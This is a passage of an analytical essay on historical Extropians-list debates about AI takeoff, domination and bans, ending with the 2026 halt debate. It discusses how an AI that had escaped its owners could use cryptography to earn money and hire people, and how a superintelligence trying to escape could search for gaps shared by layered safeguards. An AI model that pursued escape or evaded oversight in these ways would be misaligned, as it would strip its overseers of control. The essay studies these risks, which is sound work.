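In a list post of September 1998, Damien Sullivan drew on Chislenko's ideas to argue that such minds already existed. Nobody fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, he wrote, yet companies make them. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind, but makes decisions that rest on more prior thinking than any one person could do. Language, writing, money and law let people combine into firms, split up and recombine. During the Second World War, much of the economy turned into a war machine that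 later dissolved. If minds could be linked directly, he thought, individual lives would change completely, but an economist might notice only a modest rise in output.

Companies show that people can live alongside organisations more capable than any individual. But companies consist of people, who think at human speed, can resign and can refuse orders. A company cannot make ten thousand copies of its best engineer overnight, whereas the owner of an AI model can copy the model that many times, given enough hardware. Sullivan's comparison is therefore a poor guide to how much faster an organisation of machines might become.

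### Nielsen's doubt that AI would want to rule

Even if one machine got far ahead, Michael Nielsen saw no reason to assume it would take over. In 1998 he defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control of every area in which people care about being dominant, and he called the prediction that one would emerge highly questionable. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both reasonably be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, and superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche that people hardly use.

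The examples are less comforting than he intended. Feynman didn't want to rule anyone, but he helped build the atomic bomb. Bacteria have survived us because they are everywhere and multiply quickly, and we kill them whenever they get in our way. Machines also need land and electricity, so their niche already overlaps with ours.

Nielsen later became much more worried. He worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, then began to doubt whether this was wise. Nielsen (2024) wrote that superintelligence was probably one to three decades away and discussed several ways it could lead to catastrophe. He treated this risk as one case of a broader problem: deeper understanding of the world gives people more power to damage it, even if no machine wants to dominate anybody.

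The same spread of technology that, in Sandberg's argument, prevents anyone from ruling also gives more people access to dangerous tools. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes Epoch's comparison of hacking ability, in which the best open model of October 2026 was about level with the best closed models of that spring. Defenders therefore had only about half a year before attackers could download an equally capable model.

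### May and the weakening of governments

May was mainly concerned with human rulers. In November 1993 Greg Downing, a reader of the Extropians list, asked what members should do about government. May (1993) replied with *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which he had written in an hour in 1988, and predicted that cryptography would weaken the state and perhaps bring it down fairly abruptly.

May (1994) explained the tools in *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*. Encryption hides what people write to each other, and remailers hide who is writing to whom. A message can travel through several remailers in layers of encryption, and each machine removes one layer and learns only the next address. People can use a secret key to sign messages under an invented name, and because nobody else can forge the signature, the name can earn a reputation. Digital cash would let them pay one another untraceably.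 Governments would then struggle to tax or regulate transactions because they could not tell which continent the parties were on.

May thought people who worked for Lockheed or behind a supermarket counter would still pay taxes, but consultants and writers would shelter much of their income. As word spread, those still paying would stop supporting the system. He called this sudden shift a "crypto phase change" and preferred that term to "singularity" because he thought nothing in the world ever becomes infinite. He thought governments could prevent the shift only with police-state methods such as inspecting all data traffic.

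May was right about much of the technology. Epstein (2018), reporting his death that December, called him a significant influence on bitcoin and WikiLeaks. But the tax revolt never came. Governments in rich countries still collect about a third of national income, roughly as they did in 1993, and most people's wages, homes and shops remain easy for them to find.

May wrote little about AI in the posts that survive. *The Cyphernomicon*, his 1994 guide to the Cypherpunks' ideas, is mainly about cryptography, privacy and the law. His clearest known statement on AI is in a Cypherpunks message of July 1994, where he declined to repeat his old arguments but agreed with Vinge that the key technology would be an AI able to design a better successor. He had "deep doubts" about Vinge's dates. He thought that progress was slow and that basic conceptual problems remained unsolved, and he worried about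 economic incentives and the difficulty of "crossing the desert", presumably the long period in which research costs money and earns none. When someone suggested 2050, he answered, "Maybe. But only maybe."

He also thought that talk of the singularity distracted clever people from dull work such as designing chips. That work turned out to matter a great deal, because researchers later trained large neural networks on graphics chips. By then, sales to video game players had funded more than a decade of improvements to those chips.

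May did not apply his political argument to AI in these messages, and its implications for AI are unclear. Cryptography can protect a small group's AI from a government, but an AI that had escaped its owners could also use it to earn money and hire people, because a program can hold a secret key as easily as a person can. The largest models, however, need data centres that use as much electricity as a town, and encryption cannot hide those.

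### Yudkowsky's feedback loop

Yudkowsky's objection applies to most of these arguments, because they assume that followers can keep up with the leader. On 18 September 1998 he told the list that once technology can improve intelligence, the speed of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and "you are no longer dealing with the _human_ progress curve". He expected the singularity between an hour and a year after the first AI with superhuman scientific abilities.

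Yudkowsky had illustrated the idea with computers that do their own research. Suppose they need two years to double their speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches four years, at which point their speed would become infinite. Yudkowsky said this was only an illustration, since nothing guarantees that the doublings continue, but he thought it understated the case because it left out improvements in the quality of thought.

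Hanson objected that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown for half a century without shortening the doubling time in proportion. Sullivan added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He said this loop had so far produced only exponential growth, and he saw no reason for it to become explosive.

The disagreement is about how much more work each doubling takes than the one before. If each takes 1.5 times as much, the machines' extra speed more than makes up for it, and the series ends after eight years. If each takes exactly twice as much, every doubling takes two years and growth is steady. If each takes more than twice as much, progress slows down. Nobody in 1998 had good evidence for what this figure was for intelligence itself.

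If Yudkowsky was right, a short lead could become decisive. In his four-year example, a follower three months behind would have completed only four doublings when the leader's curve went vertical. Sandberg could answer that faster thinking would also help followers copy the leader, but they would have only those three months to do it.

The lag in days therefore matters less than the number of doublings that fit into it. By Mozilla's figures, open models in September 2026 were about 0.8 of a doubling behind closed ones and were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. So far the forces Sandberg described seem to be working, at least among the models that companies have released.

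## Whether to stop self-improving AI: Leitl, Metzger and the 2026 debate

Eugen Leitl, a chemist who also worked with computers, agreed with Yudkowsky that self-improving AI might take off very fast. Leitl therefore wanted to stop anyone from building it, while Yudkowsky wanted to build it first and make sure it was friendly. They argued about this on the list between 2000 and 2002. Yudkowsky now calls for a halt himself, while More and Metzger worry more about what people would lose by holding AI back.

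### How Leitl came to want a ban

Leitl became an opponent only later. In July 1998 he thought plotting trends was much less interesting than "participating in a full-blown Singularity". He had high hopes for evolvable hardware, which uses chips that software can rewire. A program tries many random designs on such a chip, keeps the ones that work best and varies them again. In September 1999 he predicted that breeding an AI this way would be comparatively easy and that "human-coded AI will never become relevant".

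By May 2001 the same method frightened Leitl. He argued that hardware was improving much faster than programmers' ability to use it, so the world's networked computers would soon be capable of far more than their software made use of. Someone would then evolve a program that used them well and release it, perhaps by accident. People would quickly lose control, and might die as a side effect of the program's growth.

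Sandberg asked why the jump in software should be sudden. If hardware progress slowed for a while, he argued, companies would have good reason to use their existing chips better, and software would catch up gradually. Leitl admitted that he had assumed a sudden jump and suggested two causes. The procedure that generates new variations can itself evolve, speeding up later progress, and the program could take over other computers on the network. He also conceded that if the new methods proved useful early, everyone would rush to adopt them and no explosion would follow. Something like that rush began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests.

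Leitl was at his most extreme in the autumn of 2000. In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) quotes him as willing to "literally nuke individual facilities" if the threat was convincing, and asks whether he knew better than the people inside. Leitl argued that a mistake by him would kill some researchers, while a mistake by them would kill everybody. Yudkowsky replied that bombing the wrong laboratory could also kill everyone, by leaving the world with no AI to protect it from runaway nanotechnology. Leitl said he would bomb the nanotechnologists too. Yudkowsky thought coercion "only makes the situation worse" and hoped everyone on the list believed in free enterprise.

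The argument seems to have surprised Leitl, who told Brian Atkins, the director of Yudkowsky's institute, that its logic had driven him to a position "I formerly wouldn't dream to hold". He thought it was too early to act on this view, because he expected no serious threat for two or three decades. In October 2000 he wrote that enforcement would be violent and oppressive, and would soon do more harm than good by provoking people to rebel. He wanted no regulation until AI was close to being dangerous. Even then, he thought, people could only delay the singularity, and he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2050.

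The delay was meant to give people time to upload themselves, and all restrictions would end once everyone who wanted to had done so. Finney could not see how this would help, since the first upload to enhance itself could gain power over all the others. He also pointed out that most people found the idea of uploading repulsive. Leitl had no good answer to the first objection, and in 2001 he raised a version of it himself, warning that impatient early uploads might not wait for the rest.

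### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might endanger the human species. His essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), became the best-known case for giving up some research altogether. A year later Leitl sided with Joy, though he asked only that people "hold the horses until we're ready".

Yudkowsky answered with an example in which an attempt to give up a technology has a 1% chance of removing the risk completely. The other 99% of the time, it drives the work into secret projects, which carry a 60% risk of wiping everyone out. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 60%, or 59.4%. If going ahead openly carries a 20% risk, the attempt makes things much worse.

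The calculation is correct, but the answer depends on numbers that Yudkowsky made up for illustration. With the same two risks, a ban would be the better choice if it had more than a two-in-three chance of working. If open development were as dangerous as secret development, a ban would be the better choice even with a 1% chance of working.

### The dispute of June 2002

The fullest exchange came on 8 and 9 June 2002, in a thread called "fluffy funny or hungry beaver?". Leitl opened by calling it "dangerously irresponsible" to start a hard takeoff on purpose. He wanted to slow down the riskiest experiments and develop technologies that made people less vulnerable. He thought AI at the level of insects or small mammals was fairly safe, but he proposed regulating research on seed AI during what he called the vulnerability window, the period when people still have slow biological bodies and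 depend on a fragile planet.

His first premise was that a seed AI that takes off will destroy humanity by default. Leitl had argued in May that most of the ways such a mind could grow are unfriendly, so any constraints on it would have to be "watertight". They would also have to prevent evolution, because if the AI copies itself, the copies that multiply fastest will take over. Yudkowsky replied that, at current levels of computing power, someone clever enough to build a seed AI would not necessarily get it wrong. On the computers of 2002, perhaps only someone who understood minds very well could have built one, but with enough computing power someone might build one without that understanding. Leitl expected this to happen, and Yudkowsky's reply did not cover it.

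Leitl next claimed that nobody can foresee how a mind will grow once it far exceeds human level. He asked how "a few monkeys" could work backwards from a good result to the right starting program. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to fix the path of growth. A Friendly AI would study its programmers' moral judgements, work out the reasoning behind them and adopt it, including the habit of correcting that reasoning. It could then help to find the programmers' mistakes. This is a better idea than a list of fixed rules, but Yudkowsky admitted that it works only "if the mind can see the mistake as a mistake". He did not say how anyone would check this before the AI became too powerful to correct.

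Leitl and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about trust. Leitl would not trust anyone "who goes on two legs" to build such a machine, and Yudkowsky did not trust human judgement on that scale either. His solution was to give the programmers no special influence over the AI's values, so that any competent team would produce the same result. Leitl objected that building a machine to make the decision is already a decision. Yudkowsky said that building it gave him no undue influence. That may be true of the AI's values, but his team would still have taken a risk on behalf of billions of people who had not agreed to it.

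Leitl objected morally to absolute enforcement, which he called intrinsically evil whatever the rules were. He was referring to Yudkowsky's "Sysop Scenario", in which a superintelligence controls the world's underlying hardware and blocks harmful acts, as an operating system blocks a forbidden command. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between a gun that will not fire and the threat of prison, except that the first works better and causes less fear. But he called altering people's thoughts "entirely evil", and said he had stopped promoting the scenario.

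Yudkowsky's best example was slavery, which modern societies outlaw but have not eliminated, and which a machine could make impossible. But slavery is an easy case, because almost everyone now agrees about it. Leitl valued ordinary moral consensus because it adapts, and he was glad that none of its enforcers are omnipotent. People have often got rid of bad laws by breaking them first, which nobody could do under perfect enforcement. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would recognise this argument if it was a good one, so the outcome again depended on having built the AI correctly.

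### Whether a ban could work

Leitl did much worse on practical matters. Yudkowsky argued that attempts to slow research would hold back universities and non-profit groups before companies, companies before armies, and liberal democracies before rogue states, so the least careful builders would get there first. Leitl put off the question of enforcement, and when Yudkowsky demanded a scenario, he answered, "I don't have a specific scenario. (Duh, I'm just a monkey)". He had already disowned an earlier scenario of his own as too idiotic to discuss. In it, five uploads would hold off enhancing themselves while they uploaded millions of other people.

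On 12 June another member, Rafal Smigrodzki, asked what a halt would require in practice. The next day Leitl suggested making software vendors liable for insecure products, breaking up monopolies, and building networks that people could split apart in an emergency. He also wanted someone to track hardware purchases, published research and competent AI researchers. He wrote that these measures guaranteed nothing but would lower the risk with tolerable drawbacks.

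Smigrodzki objected that most researchers meant to build AI on their own machines, so safer networks would only slow its spread. Leitl replied that evolving a human-level AI would take an absurd amount of hardware, and that large facilities are impossible to hide. He compared the rules he wanted to those for genetic work on dangerous pathogens, which also requires trained experts, special supplies and a big budget. He added that the sudden disappearance of several leading researchers from public view would also be a warning.

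Ames (2002), another list member, thought all such control impossible because people could run the experiments on any of millions of computers. So far Leitl has been closer to the truth, because companies train the largest models in data centres too big to hide from a government that is looking for them. Leitl's comparison works less well after training, when a finished model can run on far less hardware and anyone with a copy can make another.

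Leitl never addressed competition between states. Smigrodzki thought a ban would require political union with China and Russia, or a war against them, because military laboratories would otherwise build the AI. When asked about those laboratories, Leitl said he had no idea whether they could build it.

Uploading was the weakest part of Leitl's case. Yudkowsky asked how there could be enough computing power to upload millions of people before anyone had used it to build an AI. Leitl could not say that uploading was easier, because a year earlier he had explained at length why it was harder. He replied that people should "obviously" advance the alternatives and prevent the AI. His uploading plan therefore depended on the ban, and he had not shown that the ban would work. But the lack of a good alternative did not make Yudkowsky's plan safe.

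Finney thought both men were too confident that AI was near, and expected other technologies to cause trouble long before AI did. Leitl in fact expected human-level AI to take decades. Smigrodzki asked Leitl why he was so angry about projects he considered hopeless. Leitl agreed that no current project was a threat, but said the ideas were dangerous because they might motivate people with a better chance of succeeding.

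He was right about that. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in general AI and helping DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get its early funding.

### Yudkowsky's change of position

Yudkowsky now argues for the halt he once called wishful thinking. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, call for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. International inspectors would monitor every large collection of AI chips, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also outlaw research into more efficient methods. If a country refused to shut down a forbidden data centre, the treaty's signatories would have to be willing to destroy it.

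This is close to what Leitl proposed, from tracking hardware and research to the use of bombs. Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger of going ahead has risen. His 2001 example gave open development a 20% risk, and he now puts the risk from present methods close to 100%. At that level of risk, a ban is the better choice by his own arithmetic, even if it will probably fail.

The estimate changed largely because of how people build AI. Yudkowsky had expected programmers to design a mind they understood. Companies instead train neural networks, and nobody can read most of what a trained network has learned. Leitl had expected AI to evolve, which is not the same as training, but he worried about the same opacity. In 2001 he described evolved circuits as compact, "rather opaque to analytical scrutiny" and very hard to improve by hand.

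The treaty partly answers the objection Yudkowsky raised in 2002. A ban that binds armies and rogue states as well as universities would not give the least careful developers the lead, provided the great powers agree to it and can find the data centres. Yudkowsky also has to answer the question he asked Leitl in 2000 about what would count as winning once the dangerous technologies were illegal. He and Soares suggest making people more intelligent, so that they might one day solve the problem. Leitl had also wanted to upgrade people before anyone built a self-improving AI.

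### The online debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online with More, Sandberg and Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) recounts the discussion from the viewpoint of a self-described member of the "hardline pro-AI camp". Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for their atoms. He called Friendly AI a failed project and said he would count his treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it led to a conventional war.

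More's answer was that everyone alive is already dying of ageing, and advanced AI could help to prevent it. This is the strongest argument against a halt. Age-related causes kill about 37 million people a year, or 0.45% of the world's population. Suppose AI would end those deaths as soon as it arrived. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would then be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. If Yudkowsky is even roughly right about the danger, a pause that gave people a real chance of solving the problem would reduce the risk by much more than that. More's argument succeeds only if the risk is small or if waiting would not reduce it.

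Vita-More told the others, "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades," but "We're not aligned." People with different values do live together peacefully, but none of the four could overpower the rest, whereas a superintelligence might be able to overpower everyone. Yudkowsky was sceptical of a suggestion, in line with Vita-More's older hope of improving people instead of replacing them, that it might be safer to enhance human brains, perhaps by merging them with AI.

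Mindplex attributes most of the other arguments to unnamed "participants". It names Sandberg only in an exchange about who invented the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. He and Yudkowsky each thought they might have invented it. It is therefore unclear whether Sandberg still expects AI to fail to meet his four conditions for a dominant technology, or what he thinks of a halt.

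Some participants defended a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which several imperfect safeguards each catch some of what the others miss. If three safeguards each miss one danger in ten, and they fail independently, only one danger in a thousand gets past all three. This works well against accidents, but a superintelligence trying to escape would search for gaps that all the safeguards share, so the failures would no longer be independent.

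Others wanted a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines, and "lawyer bots" to deal with risks from AI. They also argued that today's opaque models might help build a transparent successor that reasons like a scientist. Yudkowsky would presumably welcome such a machine, but the opaque models would have to be safe enough to trust with designing it.

### Metzger's opposition to restrictions

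Metzger, who founded the list, has kept much of its early politics. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* calls him a "staunch, uncompromising Extropian Libertarian" and quotes his description of himself as a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist". In 2024 he helped found Alliance for the Future, a Washington lobbying group. It argued that hasty regulation and panic about AI would do more harm than good, and that ordinary people should be free to use and build the technology.

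This argument has considerable merit. Rules written in a panic often protect large companies that can afford to comply, and they tend to outlast the panic. A worldwide halt would also need inspectors with great power over computing, and a libertarian has good reason to fear what else they would do with that power. Leitl, who hated absolute enforcement, had the same worry about his own proposals.

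The strongest reply is that markets deal with harm mostly after it has happened. Someone sues, an insurer raises its prices, and other companies learn to be more careful. If a single mistake killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or learn from it. By contrast, governments can repeal a bad law, though often slowly. Metzger's position is therefore reasonable if AI disasters will be small enough to learn from, but very dangerous if the first big one could kill everyone.

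In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, so American legislators now face the same choice.
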